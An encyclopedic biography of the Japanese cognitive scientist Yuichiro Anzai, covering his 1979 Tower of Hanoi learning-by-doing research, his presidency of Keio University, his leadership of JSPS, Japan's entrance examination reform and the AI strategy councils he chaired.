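# Yuichiro Anzai: cognitive scientist, Keio University president and chair of Japan's AI strategy councils

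## Research on learning, from Keio to Carnegie Mellon and back (1969–2001)

Yuichiro Anzai is a Japanese cognitive and computer scientist who led Keio University from 2001 to 2009 and the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS), a government agency that funds academic research, from 2011 to 2018. From 2016 he chaired the councils that advised the government on Japan's first national AI strategies. By then he had done some forty years of research on learning in people and machines.

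### Training and the years with Herbert Simon

Anzai began as an engineer, taking his first degree in 1969 and a doctorate in engineering in 1974 at Keio, a private university in Tokyo. According to *Yuichiro Anzai*, a profile from the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, the think tank he later ran, he was a postdoctoral fellow in the psychology and computer science departments at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from 1976 to 1978. He returned there in 1981–82 as a visiting assistant professor in the School of Humanities and Social Sciences.

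Anzai's post in two departments fit Carnegie Mellon's approach to AI. Tomita (2017), in *Herbert Simon*, recalls that AI research at Stanford and MIT was an extension of computer science, while the mainstream at Carnegie Mellon combined computer science with psychology. Its leading figure was Herbert Simon, who had a doctorate in political science and won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978. Anzai worked under Simon on learning and problem solving, according to the engineering society IEICE's *Honorary Member Yuichiro Anzai*.

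In the 1950s Simon had presented the General Problem Solver, a program that treated any well-defined problem as a search for a right answer among many candidates. He also held that people usually settle for a good enough answer instead of looking for the best one, as a driver takes a reasonably close parking space without checking for a closer one. Tomita, who arrived at Carnegie Mellon as a graduate student in 1981, remembers that Simon wanted to know how people think and cared little whether the work was useful.

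Cognitive science, the study of the mind as a system that processes information, grew from this work. Anzai (2017) defined the field in nearly the same words in *人工知能・認知科学・データサイエンスの相互関係*, a lecture on how AI, cognitive science and data science relate. Cognitive scientists of Simon's school wrote programs to do tasks that people do, then compared each program's steps with a person's. If the steps matched closely enough, they treated the program as a candidate explanation of what the person had done.

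Such programs were often production systems, which are made of if-then rules. A working memory holds the present situation and the current goals. On each cycle, the program compares the "if" part of its rules with the working memory, picks a rule that applies, and carries out the "then" part. That changes the memory, so a different rule may apply next. Goldwater (2010), in *Cognitive Modeling*, gives examples for a puzzle with disks: if the current goal is out of direct reach, then set a goal of meeting its preconditions; if the goal is within direct reach, then move the disk and strike the goal off the list. Because the rules are largely independent, a production system can take on a new one without changes to the others. Anzai and Simon used this property to build a program that wrote new rules for itself.

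### The Tower of Hanoi with three disks

Anzai and Simon published the result in *Psychological Review* in 1979 as *The theory of learning by doing*. They used "learning by doing" to mean improving at a task by working on it and drawing better strategies from one's own attempts, without a teacher. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Simon had already described the main strategies that solve it in 1975. The remaining question was how a person gets from a poor strategy to a good one.

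In the three-disk version of the puzzle, the disks are numbered 1 to 3 from smallest to largest, the pegs are A, B and C, and the player must move the stack from A to C. Each disk can sit on any of three pegs, and size fixes the order on each peg, so the puzzle has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. Langley (1985) points out in *Learning to Search* that these states have so many connections that a player easily goes round in loops, and that few of the many paths to the goal are optimal. A player searching blindly chooses between two legal moves at the start and usually among three after that, one of which undoes the last move.

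Two rules of thumb narrow the search. The player never moves the same disk twice in a row and never returns disk 1 to the peg it occupied before its last move. These rules determine every move except the first. The stack reaches C in seven moves if disk 1 goes to C first, but it ends up on B, the wrong peg, in the same number of moves if disk 1 goes to B first.

A player who sets subgoals can work it out. Disk 3 has to reach C. Disk 2 lies on top of it, so disk 2 must go to B. Disk 1 lies on top of disk 2, so disk 1 must go to C, and that move is legal now. The rest follows in the same way:

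| Move | Disk and pegs | What the move is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 from A to C | uncovers disk 2 |
| 2 | 2 from A to B | uncovers disk 3 |
| 3 | 1 from C to B | empties peg C |
| 4 | 3 from A to C | puts the largest disk in place |
| 5 | 1 from B to A | uncovers disk 2 |
| 6 | 2 from B to C | puts the middle disk in place |
| 7 | 1 from A to C | completes the stack |

The moves are the same as the lucky searcher's, but each now has a reason. With four disks, the same reasoning (4 to C, so 3 to B, so 2 to C, so 1 to B) gives the opposite first move, which no habit learned on three disks would produce. This reasoning is an example of means-ends analysis, in which the solver finds the largest difference between the present state and the goal, then looks for an action that removes it.

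The reasoning also gives the length of the shortest solution. To move *n* disks, a player moves *n* − 1 of them aside, moves the largest, and moves the *n* − 1 back on top. The number of moves is therefore M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which equals 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take seven moves and five take 31.

### One subject, ninety minutes

Anzai and Simon gave the five-disk puzzle to one woman and recorded what she said as she worked. Most of the known details of the session come from VanLehn's (1989) reanalysis of the transcript, *Rule acquisition events in the discovery of problem solving strategies*. During the 90-minute session, the experimenter sometimes asked her to explain a move but did not teach her how to solve the puzzle. Her written instructions, however, were to look for "a good solution procedure", not only a solution, and she could start again whenever she liked.

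She began by moving disk 1 to B, the wrong choice for five disks. After eight moves, disk 4 was on the peg that disk 5 needed. She gave up after 11 moves and correctly concluded that the first move had been the mistake. Her approach at this stage, which Anzai and Simon called selective search, consisted of the two rules of thumb described above.

On her second attempt, she started with the opposite move and solved the puzzle. Along the way, she named intermediate goals, such as getting disk 4 to B and then disk 5 to C. Anzai and Simon called this the goal-peg strategy.

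Then, unprompted, she tried the puzzle with one disk, then two, three, four and five. She solved the first two easily. At three she stopped, said "yes, yes, now it gets difficult", and then reasoned, as above, that disk 3 must go to C, so disk 2 must first go to B, so disk 1 must first go to C. Anzai and Simon called this strategy disk subgoaling.

When the experimenter asked her for one more solution with five disks, she began to talk about groups of disks as single objects, planning to move "the three that are on top" before working out how. Anzai and Simon called this last strategy pyramid subgoaling and conjectured that she had replaced the idea of a disk with that of a pyramid, which is easy to pick out visually.

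She made 130 moves in the whole session, and according to VanLehn, all but the first were optimal. All three of her complete five-disk solutions used the same 31 moves, so her moves show almost nothing about what she learned. The evidence that her strategy changed comes from her pauses and what she said.

The program that Anzai and Simon wrote to reproduce this progress keeps a trace of its recent reasoning in working memory and searches it for patterns. If a sequence of moves has led to a bad state, the program builds a rule that blocks the sequence in future. For example, moving one disk twice in a row never achieves more than a single move would, and a rule against it is one of the two that make up selective search. The program also builds rules that favour repeating sequences that have led to good states, and it combines sequences that keep turning up into chunks that it can use as single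 steps. It went through the same strategies as the woman, also without feedback, and Anzai and Simon argued from this match that the program was psychologically plausible.

### What the record can establish

A program that makes the same progress as a person proves that mechanisms of this kind are sufficient, but not that the person used them. One person's session is also weak evidence of how people in general learn, and this woman was not an average player. VanLehn thought her one of the best subjects in the literature. Having to talk throughout may have helped her notice what she was doing.

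In 1979 the program had no competitors. Ten years later, VanLehn counted three others that made some or all of the same changes of strategy by different means. Pat Langley's program analysed trees of possible moves and formed concepts of which ones to avoid. Charles Anderson's was a connectionist network, a web of simple linked units with no explicit rules. The third, by Ruiz and Newell, ran on Soar, a general model of thought developed by Allen Newell and colleagues. Because all four programs fit the same sequence of strategies, that sequence is not enough to choose between them. Comparing Anzai and Simon's program with the transcript line by line might have reduced the number of plausible explanations, but they had not done so.

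Ruiz and Newell also objected to the earlier accounts' assumptions, in particular that the solver already knows means-ends analysis. If the woman knew that method from the start, she did not need to invent subgoals, only to see how they apply to disks and pegs, so it is puzzling that she did not use them at once. Goldwater suggests that she may have thought a simpler method would do, or may not yet have known the puzzle well enough to break it into parts. Overall, Goldwater judges that the 1979 model captures each stage well but explains the transitions between stages less well. That is a serious weakness in a theory of learning, because learning consists of those transitions.

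VanLehn tried to find those passages in the transcript. He lined up the three complete solutions and saw that in each she talked at length almost only at moves 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. Anzai and Simon's strategies do not predict this. VanLehn thought she relied throughout on a few easy habits: never move the same disk twice in a row, make the move if only one is left, and put disk 1 on disk 2 when possible. These habits determine three out of every four moves, leaving only moves 1 and 5 open in the three-disk table above.

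He then fitted a set of ten rules to the transcript and looked for the moments when a new one appeared. He found 11, lasting about 75 seconds on average. At ten of them she broke off to pause, complain or reflect, whereas she talked at such length on only 5 of the other 119 moves. Eight of the 11 came when she was stuck. The other three came when she already had a good way to continue, and she seems simply to have noticed something. Soon after first using each new rule, she missed at least one chance to use it again.

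VanLehn concluded that she had behaved like a scientist, setting up small experiments and holding back methods that worked in order to find out why they worked. His model accounts for 96 per cent of her moves and stated goals, but he built six of its ten rules to fit this one transcript and called his measure of fit ad hoc. The figure therefore shows that his reading is consistent, but not that it would hold for anyone else.

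If he is right about her, she learned on purpose in this session. Theories of learning by doing generally treat learning as an automatic by-product of solving problems. In *Thinking by Doing* (2002), Neth and Payne called the 1979 theory a major breakthrough and tested this difference with 44 psychology students. Each student solved six five-disk puzzles on a computer. Some had to minimize their moves from the start, while others had to do so only on the last three puzzles, which left them free to experiment on the first three. Half the students could also hold down a key and try out moves that the computer later reversed and did not count.

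The students improved overall, but those free to experiment did not spend extra moves early on. Students with the trial mode needed fewer counted moves, but they used it to plan the current puzzle, and Neth and Payne found no clear evidence that they used it to learn about the puzzle for later. This fits the automatic view better than VanLehn's. The comparison is not quite fair to him, because the students were told to save moves, while the woman in 1979 was told to find a good procedure, and people may well learn deliberately when asked to.

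More recent work suggests that the conditions of practice matter as well as the amount. In *The effect of mode of presentation on Tower of Hanoi problem solving*, Fansher, Shah and Hélie (2022) gave 138 students a four-disk puzzle and then a five-disk one. The students worked either on a screen or mostly in their heads, with only a picture of the starting position. The researchers repeated the study with online workers. People finished more often with the screen, but those who worked in their heads took fewer moves and thought longer between them. Solving the first puzzle mentally also made people more likely to use something like subgoals on the second, although the evidence for this was modest. A likely reason is that trial and error is easy when the disks are in view, so people have more reason to look for a plan when they must remember where every disk is.

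The general claim of 1979 has held up well. People find better strategies from their own attempts, and a program can do the same by adding rules to itself. It is still unclear how the woman herself did it.

### Hokkaido, Keio and the turn to robots

Back in Japan, Anzai worked in Keio's department of management engineering. On 18 August 1979, a few months after the paper appeared, Simon lectured on "The Birth of Cognitive Science" at Keio's Mita campus, with Anzai as moderator. A decade after Simon's death in 2001, Anzai gave a conference talk in Lyon in his memory, and he quoted Simon's remark "Well, science takes a long time" in the slides for his 2017 lecture.

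From 1985 to 1988 Anzai was an associate professor at Hokkaido University, teaching social psychology and cognitive science. The post, unusual for an engineer, was in the Faculty of Letters, according to *安西祐一郎*, a Japanese profile by the foundation 東京財団政策研究所. He then returned to Keio as a professor of information and computer science in its Faculty of Science and Technology, in 1988 according to the foundation and 1987 according to IEICE. He held the chair until 2011 and was also dean of the faculty for eight of those years.

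Soon after the move, in 1989, Iwanami Shoten published Anzai's textbook in Japanese. Academic Press published the English version, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, in 1992. The title refers to two problems, getting a machine to sort what it senses into categories and getting a program to improve with experience.

In the early 1990s Anzai started a research programme on how people and robots interact. IEICE credits him with establishing the field now called human-robot interaction, but the claim comes from a text recommending him for an honour and is best read as saying that he was among the first. The programme was a considerable change from work on the Tower of Hanoi, a one-player puzzle in which nothing reacts to the player. A robot in a room with people has to take account of what they are doing and what they expect of it.

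For the following years, dblp's *BibTeX records* list publications on hearing in the guinea pig brain (1998), a sensor network to support people in their living spaces (1999), and a hand-held device for making household appliances work together over a network (2001). A project with Michita Imai and three other colleagues, published in 2003, dealt with words like "this" and "that" in conversation between people and robots. A listener has to work out what such words refer to from the positions of the speaker and the things around them, and the team studied how those physical circumstances limit the interpretation. In a related project, published in 2007, a humanoid robot pretended to listen while a person gave it directions. Questions of this kind later led Anzai to a general theory of interaction and, in 2018, to a second doctorate, in philosophy.

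In 2015 the Japanese government named Anzai a Person of Cultural Merit for pioneering work in cognitive science and for bringing it together with information science. His other honours include the Medal with Purple Ribbon, the achievement award of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the French Palmes académiques, and honorary doctorates from the École Centrale de Nantes and Yonsei University.

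## Leading Keio University, research funding and education reform (1993–2018)

Anzai did most of his work on robots while holding office. He was dean of Keio's Faculty of Science and Technology from 1993 to 2001, and in those years the faculty reorganised its departments and then its graduate school.

### Dean of science and technology

Keio University lists four departments that the faculty founded in 1996: electronics and electrical engineering, applied physics and physico-informatics, system design engineering, and information and computer science. In 2000 the faculty reorganized graduate study into three broad schools. IEICE credits Anzai with devoted work on these reforms and on a department of bioscience and informatics.

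The slogan in Keio University's *基本理念 Basic Philosophy* (2025) is "From Vertical Segmentation to Creative Networks". Undergraduates would still learn one discipline thoroughly, but they would also see how it connected with neighbouring ones. Graduate students would work across fields. In a later review of its work, the graduate school explained that narrow specialisms working separately had not been able to solve the problems science had begun to reach, such as living things, the global environment and social systems. The faculty calls the effort unprecedented in the world. The idea resembles the mixing of disciplines that Anzai had known at Carnegie Mellon.

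### The plan of 2002

Anzai became president of Keio in 2001. The president runs the university, its affiliated schools and its teaching hospital, and chairs the board of trustees. That September, Anzai announced a "grand design" for the new century, and the following July he sent all staff a five-year programme to begin carrying it out.

Anzai (2002), in *総合改革プラン 2002 ～ 2006* (a "comprehensive reform plan"), attributed Keio's financial trouble to the centre controlling the budgets while each campus, faculty and school ran its own affairs. A faculty therefore had little say over its money and little reason to economise. Under the plan, each unit could spend 3 per cent of its allotted budget as it chose, even on staff. If a unit's results markedly affected the whole institution's finances, the centre could use an equivalent 3 per cent for the common good.

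The hospital, the largest single problem, had been losing about 4 billion yen a year, and Anzai expected national health reforms to cut its income further. He wanted the combined loss of the medical school and hospital to fall below 3 per cent of their budget by the 2006 financial year, which he estimated would require an improvement of about 5 billion yen. A new board would supervise the hospital's management and recommend its director.

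Anzai planned a law school and a graduate school of "strategic conception", both to open in April 2004. The latter would train leaders to forecast uncertain developments, choose goals and build long-term plans. He wanted to raise the number of foreign students, and of Keio students taking courses abroad, to perhaps 1,000 each. He also called for more teaching of what he called "word power", the ability to think soundly in Japanese and foreign languages. He considered this one of the things Japanese education most lacked, a view relevant to the examination reform he led a decade later.

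Keio carried out the management reforms unevenly. According to its self-assessment of about 2011, the operating balance improved on schedule until 2008. That year, the university stopped paying and promoting its administrative managers mainly by seniority. Managers now hold a grade for a fixed term, can lose it, and can apply for a higher one. Three years later, Keio was still negotiating with the union over the same change for other administrative staff. The plan had also promised a system for evaluating budgets across the institution, but Keio acknowledged in the self-assessment that it still had no such system to check what its spending achieved.

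### A faculty of pharmacy

The most lasting structural change of Anzai's presidency was Keio's merger with Kyoritsu University of Pharmacy, a private Tokyo institution founded as a women's college in 1930. Anzai and Kyoritsu's president, Yoshiyuki Hashimoto, announced the talks in November 2006, according to The Japan Times' *Keio to absorb pharmacy school* (2006). They signed the agreement on 26 March 2007. The education minister approved the merger on 28 September, according to Asia Research News' *Keio University receives approval from MEXT for its merger with Kyoritsu University* (2007), and it took effect on 1 April 2008.

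Kyoritsu had good reasons to look for a partner. The number of pharmacy schools in Japan rose from 46 in 2002 to 74 in 2008, while the number of university applicants was falling (Mochizuki, 2018, *The Past, Present, and Future of the Keio University Faculty of Pharmacy*). From 2006, the pharmacy degree also took six years and included long practical training in hospitals and pharmacies, which a school that taught only pharmacy and had no hospital struggled to arrange. Keio had a hospital, a medical school and a nursing faculty.

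The new arrangement took years to work well. Keio's hospital had never trained more than 20 pharmacy students at once, and at first the students spent most of their time dispensing drugs and preparing injections. By 2018 the hospital had halved the time spent on this work and doubled the time on wards, where students advised patients and worked with medical teams. The entrance score on the scale that Japanese cram schools use rose from about 60 to 65 or more. The number of graduates going to work in pharmacies halved, and the number joining drug companies doubled. Mochizuki, who taught at Kyoritsu before the merger and later ran the hospital's pharmacy department, gives a favourable account, but she also reports that Keio still teaches medicine, nursing and pharmacy on three separate campuses, which makes it harder to share equipment and classes.

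### The anniversary and the investment losses

To mark its 150th anniversary in 2008, Keio began a ten-year programme in October 2005 to rebuild ageing facilities, open a new primary and lower secondary school in Yokohama, and create a fund for teaching and research. Two graduate schools also opened under the programme, one for media design and one for system design and management. Asia Research News describes the aim of the second as training people to redesign technical and social systems, which is close to the aim of the strategic school in the 2002 plan.

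The whole programme would cost more than 90 billion yen. Keio planned to raise 25 billion from donors and cover the rest by managing its running costs better. Pledges passed the target within three years and had reached about 28.6 billion yen when the appeal closed in 2010. The rest of the plan depended on steady surpluses, which the financial crisis of September 2008 wiped out.

By the end of March 2009, Keio's securities were worth 53.5 billion yen less than it had paid for them, according to a newspaper article reproduced in StudyLink Japan's *Crisis puts universities on steep learning curve* (2009). Keio wrote off 16.9 billion yen of the loss and carried the rest as unrealised losses, most of them in investment trusts. It reported a deficit of 26.9 billion yen for the year, more than a tenth of its spending.

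The 26.9 billion yen deficit was calculated by subtracting both spending and money set aside for buildings and other permanent assets from income. Japanese private schools at the time also reported income minus spending alone, and by that measure Keio was only 1.5 billion yen short. Without the investment write-off, it would have had a surplus of about 15 billion. The write-off came just when Keio had committed itself to a large building programme.

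The crisis does not explain all of Keio's losses, because unrealised losses already stood at 22.5 billion yen in March 2008, six months before the crash. Other private universities had made similarly risky investments. Sophia University reported unrealised losses of 11.8 billion yen, and Komazawa University lost 15.4 billion yen on derivatives and dismissed its chief director. Kenji Uno, an analyst at the Daiwa Institute of Research, said that a regional bank would have 20 to 30 people managing its assets, while private universities expected high returns from a few staff who also had other duties. As president, Anzai was responsible for Keio's finances, but the press reports do not identify who chose the investments.

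Anzai had left office by the time the accounts came out. On 24 April 2009 Keio announced that Atsushi Seike, a labour economist, would succeed him in late May. The Japan Times' *Seike picked to take the helm at Keio* (2009) called the choice a surprise, because many had expected a third four-year term for Anzai, and credited Anzai with "sweeping reforms". Seike argued that presidents should serve no more than two terms, and Keio later wrote a limit into its rules. He also warned that economic hardship would force changes in how the university used its people and money. No public statement from the time connects the investment losses with the end of Anzai's presidency.

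In July Keio postponed the Yokohama school, which it had planned to open in April 2011. In a statement quoted in The Japan Times' *Investment losses put the kibosh on Keio University building plan* (2009), it cited a "change in financial conditions". The new leadership rewrote the investment rules, strengthened the committee that oversees investments and sold some of the worst holdings. Income exceeded spending again in the 2010 financial year, by 2.5 billion yen. Even then, Keio's financial assets covered barely half of the reserves it was supposed to hold, nearly 20 percentage points less than five years earlier.

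### Research funding at JSPS

In 2011 Anzai became president of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science. Its largest task is to distribute the education ministry's Grants-in-Aid for Scientific Research, known as *kakenhi*, worth more than 200 billion yen a year. Researchers in any field propose their own topics, and other academics judge the proposals. Most grants are small. In the 2010 financial year Keio held 872 grants, more than any other private university, with about 2.4 billion yen in direct funding, or some 2.8 million yen each.

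The main change to grant review in Anzai's time applied to grants starting in 2018. Until then, researchers had applied under one of several hundred narrow headings, which suited established specialisms better than work that fell between them. JSPS and the ministry replaced these with 306 basic sections for smaller grants, 65 medium-sized sections for larger ones and 11 broad sections for the largest. For most smaller grants, reviewers now score the proposals, read one another's comments and score the borderline cases again, without meeting. For larger grants, one panel now reads the proposals and discusses them together. The reform had the same purpose as the reorganisation of Keio's science faculty, but JSPS and the ministry worked on it jointly, and Anzai's personal part in it is hard to isolate.

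Research integrity became an urgent issue in 2014, when scientists at the government institute RIKEN had to retract two papers in *Nature* that described a supposedly simple way to make stem cells. JSPS published a textbook on responsible research the next year, and the grant rules came to require research ethics training.

Anzai also chaired the Global Research Council, a voluntary association in which the heads of national funding agencies agree on common, non-binding principles. JSPS helped host its annual meeting in Tokyo in 2015. Anzai had earlier been president of the Association of Pacific Rim Universities, a network of research universities, and of Japan's main association of private universities.

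### Education policy before the examination reform

Anzai was already advising the government on education while he led Keio. In February 2008 he headed the universities subcommittee of the Central Council for Education, the education minister's chief advisory body, which was then drafting a national plan for education. The draft had few figures for student numbers or public spending. Two months before it appeared, Anzai and three colleagues had submitted a proposal that gave figures for what higher education should look like in 2025. The four argued that by then people should be able, at any time and in any place, to draw on the knowledge that universities create. Obunsha (2008), an educational publisher, called the proposal the "Anzai plan" and described it as bold.

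A year later he was chairing another government panel, on rebuilding education. When the prime minister asked experts how to overcome the economic crisis, Anzai's proposals included making Japan a country of lifelong learning and eliminating disparities in education.

By 2014 he chaired the whole Central Council. In an interview with Recruit College Management (2014), a magazine for university administrators, he said the reform then under discussion was meant for people who would be working twenty years later. He expected that the world would have several centres of power, with complications that would affect Japan, and that the population would be much older. He thought having fewer young people could benefit them, because those who developed their abilities would have more choice of jobs. In his view, they would need independence, diversity and the ability to work with others.

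Anzai headed the Future Skills Project, in which companies and universities taught students together. He told PROVISION (2015), a magazine published by IBM Japan, that many personnel managers complained that new graduates were unprepared for working life. He said young Japanese now had to compete with able people from abroad, both inside and outside their own companies.

### The entrance examination reform

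About half a million people a year took the National Center Test, a multiple-choice examination held each January. Many universities used its scores to select students, often together with their own examinations. Because so much depended on the scores, high schools taught what was on the test.

In December 2014 the Central Council recommended replacing it. The council wanted a test of thinking, judgement and expression as well as knowledge, with some written answers, more than one sitting a year and, eventually, delivery by computer. It also argued that the country had to abandon the common belief that selection is fair only when everyone sits the same test of recall and single points decide who gets in.

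Anzai then chaired a second council on how to put this into practice, which delivered its final report in March 2016. The report was more cautious, leaving the idea of several sittings for further study and proposing to start with short written answers and add longer ones some years later.

The argument for written answers was that a candidate can pick out a correct option without being able to produce it. To write even a few sentences, a candidate has to select evidence, put it in order and express a conclusion. If the examination required this, schools would have to teach it. The reasoning on English was similar. The Center Test covered reading and listening, so schools had little reason to spend time on speaking. Testing the speaking of half a million people on one weekend was impractical, but universities could use the results of existing commercial tests of all four skills.

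In 2017 the ministry settled the details of the new Common Test, which would begin in January 2021. It would include three short written questions in Japanese and three in mathematics. Candidates would take an approved outside English test up to twice in their last year of school.

Both parts raised fairness problems that the 2014 argument had not addressed. The English tests differed in purpose and design, so critics doubted that their results could be compared. Some tests cost more than 20,000 yen a sitting. A pupil from a rich family in a city could take them repeatedly for practice, while one on a remote island would also have to pay for travel and a hotel. These objections had nothing to do with attachment to single points. In October 2019 the education minister, Koichi Hagiuda, drew further criticism by saying on television that candidates should compete within their means. On 1 November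 he postponed the use of the outside tests.

The objections to written answers were practical. A private contractor would have to mark about half a million scripts to the same standard in a few weeks, using thousands of temporary markers. Candidates also estimate their own scores before deciding where to apply, and in a trial about three in ten misjudged their written answers in Japanese. The organisers could make marking more consistent by prescribing more closely what an answer had to contain, but the questions would then test less independent thought, which was the reason for having them. Hagiuda withdrew the written questions on 17 December 2019. The Common Test began in 2021 without either element, and later that year the ministry gave up plans to introduce them in the next revision of the examination.

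Anzai's councils were right that a high-stakes test shapes teaching, but they put too much of the reform into one national examination, where half a million people need comparable marks quickly and any unequal cost becomes a national grievance. The ministry is largely responsible for the details, since it chose the contractor and the English scheme after Anzai's council had finished, but the difficulties of marking and access followed from the basic design. The English scheme also fit poorly with Anzai's 2009 proposal for a country without disparities in education.

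### Active learning and school informatics

Anzai wanted to change more than the examination. In the summary of a lecture in August 2016, he described "a great transformation of education that will decide Japan's future", from passive schooling to active learning, in which pupils investigate, discuss and solve problems for themselves. He called information and communication technology one of its foundations. Active learning clearly resembles learning by doing, although the 1979 study did not deal with classrooms.

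Computer scientists saw the reform as an opportunity for their own subject. In August 2015 five members of the Information Processing Society of Japan interviewed Anzai, who had once headed the society, about informatics education. Takei (2016), in *現在進行中の教育改革とわが国の情報教育のあり方への期待*, hoped that the reform would bring findings from the science of learning into lesson design and help the high-school subject "Information", which still had problems dating from its introduction. He thought the greatest need was for teachers who properly understood the technology, and that university informatics departments were responsible for training them.

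Although the two examination reforms were abandoned, the Common Test has included an informatics paper since January 2025. The national AI strategies on which Anzai advised also made education in data and computing a target.

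## Chairing Japan's AI strategy councils (from 2016)

Anzai had led JSPS for more than four years when the government asked him to help bring its AI research together. Three ministries were funding this research separately: the communications ministry had the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), the education and science ministry had RIKEN, and the economy ministry had the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). On 12 April 2016 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe announced an AI Technology Strategy Council that would work across the three ministries. In a lecture in Osaka in May 2017, Anzai quoted Abe's instruction that the government settle its research goals and a roadmap for industry before the fiscal year ended in March 2017.

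### Members and powers

Anzai chaired the council, and Kazuo Kyuma, a full-time member of the government's main science and innovation council, was its adviser. The nine other founding members were the heads of NICT, RIKEN, AIST and two research funding agencies, the presidents of the universities of Tokyo and Osaka, and two representatives of Keidanren, the main business federation. Senior officials from the three ministries also attended, but no member represented start-ups or consumers.

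The government called the council a "control tower", but its strategy did not give it a budget or authority over ministry spending. The council could set goals, review progress and refer proposals for legal changes to other bodies. One group under it coordinated research, and another handled the roadmap, training, data and start-ups. Other panels handled ethics, intellectual property and personal data.

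Anzai also held two posts that brought him closer to the funding. He directed the "cyber" area of PRISM, a Cabinet Office programme that steered the ministries' AI projects towards the roadmap's priorities, and a project on big data and AI in SIP, the government's cross-ministry research programme.

### The strategy of March 2017

The council that Anzai chaired finished its strategy on 31 March 2017. Its members thought American companies led in AI mainly because they controlled search engines and other internet platforms, and so had the most data. Japan had good data from its factories, and sensors were beginning to collect more from the physical world. The council therefore looked for problems outside the internet. It chose productivity, health and care, and mobility, because these were urgent, mattered to the economy and seemed likely to benefit from AI. Information security was a fourth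 field that supported the others.

The council expected progress in three phases. Until about 2020, each field would use AI with its own data. From then until some point between 2025 and 2030, AI and data would come into general use across fields. After that, the fields would connect with one another in what the council called an ecosystem. In health, for example, the roadmap went from AI that assists doctors to sensors on every person and routine preventive medicine. The dates referred only to what would be technically possible, and the council warned that laws and public acceptance could delay actual use.

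It divided the research among the three institutes as follows:

| Institute | Main work | Shared projects |
|---|---|---|
| NICT | language processing, speech translation, brain research | health and care; mobility |
| RIKEN | basic research, especially algorithms that learn from little data | productivity; health and care |
| AIST | applications in industry, such as better robot movement | all three fields |

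Because of copyright law, even three public institutes could not simply share material collected from the web with each other, so the council suggested that researchers without the data take temporary or joint posts at the institute that held it.

Japan was also short of AI specialists. The council estimated that 11 leading universities, including Keio, produced about 864 master's graduates and 155 doctoral graduates a year in AI. The economy ministry expected a shortage of nearly 48,000 specialists in AI, big data and connected devices by 2020.

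The council acknowledged that nobody fully understood in principle how deep learning worked, but argued that this should not restrict development and that developers should test their systems thoroughly as they went along. It also noted that a system's performance and safety depend partly on the data and surroundings in which people use it, so service providers and users, as well as manufacturers, need to understand it.

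### The forecast for self-driving cars

The mobility roadmap used the standard levels of automation. At levels 1 and 2, the system assists a driver. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must take over when asked. At level 4, it needs no human help within a defined area or set of conditions. The council expected cars to move up through these levels until people could use travel time for work or leisure. It aimed to eliminate accidents caused by human error by 2030, although the chart attached to the strategy listed only fewer such accidents and no deaths from them as the goal.

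In March 2021, Honda began leasing the first level 3 cars, which could drive themselves in traffic jams on expressways. Level 4 became legal on Japanese roads in April 2023, and the first service opened the next month in Eiheiji, a small town where slow carts follow the route of a former railway. Other places have since opened level 4 services, but they still run only on approved routes and in approved areas.

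The council was right about the order of events, though this was easy to predict because each level is harder than the one before. Its timing also holds up fairly well, because the second phase could last until 2030. The accident target holds up less well, because cars in Japan typically stay in use for more than ten years. People will still be driving most of them in 2030, however good the technology is by then.

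### Recommendations of May 2017

In the Osaka lecture, Anzai added his own recommendations, several of them for companies. He advised them to identify technology that already works and use it at once, while preparing for the time when everyone has it. He also advised them to develop complete solutions as well as components, recruit worldwide, and appoint a chief digital officer responsible for data, security and hiring. He took his definition of strategy from the management scholar Michael Porter, for whom it means choosing a position, accepting trade-offs and making activities fit together. Funding a little of everything does not meet that definition, whether a country or a company does it.

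He also listed kinds of support for innovation, most of which only a government could provide in full. They included help for start-ups, changes to tax, procurement and employment rules, and training for computing specialists to work in companies that use AI as well as those that sell it. He wanted people to structure data for use from the start. In research, he advised against following fashion. His examples of useful topics were deep learning from small amounts of data, transferring what a system has learned to a new field, and explaining the causes of its results.

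### Criticism from the chair

Over the following year Anzai became openly dissatisfied. The Cabinet Office and the health, agriculture and transport ministries joined the council in December 2017. Just before a government meeting on AI on 1 February 2018, Anzai told Hiroto Izumi, a special adviser to the prime minister, that the ministries were still working separately. Izumi repeated this to everyone at the meeting, and Anzai then told them that setting up a council achieved nothing by itself.

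He asked the government to back start-ups and help them work with established companies. He also wanted more flexible hiring and pay, because good people were leaving for jobs abroad, and he thought universities had been slow to change. Finally, he asked for a way to measure how much AI contributes to productivity, which is hard to isolate because companies use AI in so many kinds of work.

At the same meeting Anzai favored agreements on which data companies would share, like those SIP researchers were working out for three-dimensional road maps. He denied wanting companies to make all their data public, saying that data have value and companies will not give them away.

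On 26 June 2018 the council discussed a draft action plan for seven ministries and agencies. Its targets included at least 20 practical applications by 2022, each raising productivity by 10 per cent or more. The official presenting the plan admitted that nobody had properly checked whether the listed measures would achieve the goals. The training programmes would reach hundreds or thousands of people, while the estimated shortage was 50,000 advanced IT specialists and 300,000 others. Kenichiro Yamanishi of Keidanren objected that the plan merely collected what each ministry was already doing.

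Anzai agreed with much of this. When members called for better coordination, he replied that it should already exist and that the time for discussing it had passed. He thought the plan merely continued earlier policies, whereas he saw AI as a way to start changing the structure of industry and employment. He said the division of pupils into arts and sciences had nothing to do with AI and came only from the way Japan organised its schools.

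His sharpest criticism was that the members talked about the workers they needed but hardly considered what a young person would gain by spending years on AI and then perhaps being discarded. A RIKEN official had just said that some people who had trained in the life sciences during an earlier boom were now without proper jobs. Anzai proposed that the state fund companies to offer doctoral students serious internships at about 600,000 yen a month.

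Izumi was even blunter. The draft contained a promise to expand measures that worked and abolish those that did not, and he suspected the officials had no idea how to do it. Japan's medical research agency had pooled several ministries' budgets, he said, but even there cooperation existed mainly as arrows on a chart. He doubted an ad hoc council could do better. He added that Anzai probably did not believe Japan could win with this plan, and invited him to say so. Anzai thanked him for his "very powerful words" and closed the meeting.

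By then the council had approved the plan, on the understanding that it would keep changing. Anzai was most troubled by how companies hire and pay people and how schools and universities teach. He could do little about either because the research institutes on the council controlled neither.

### AI Strategy 2019

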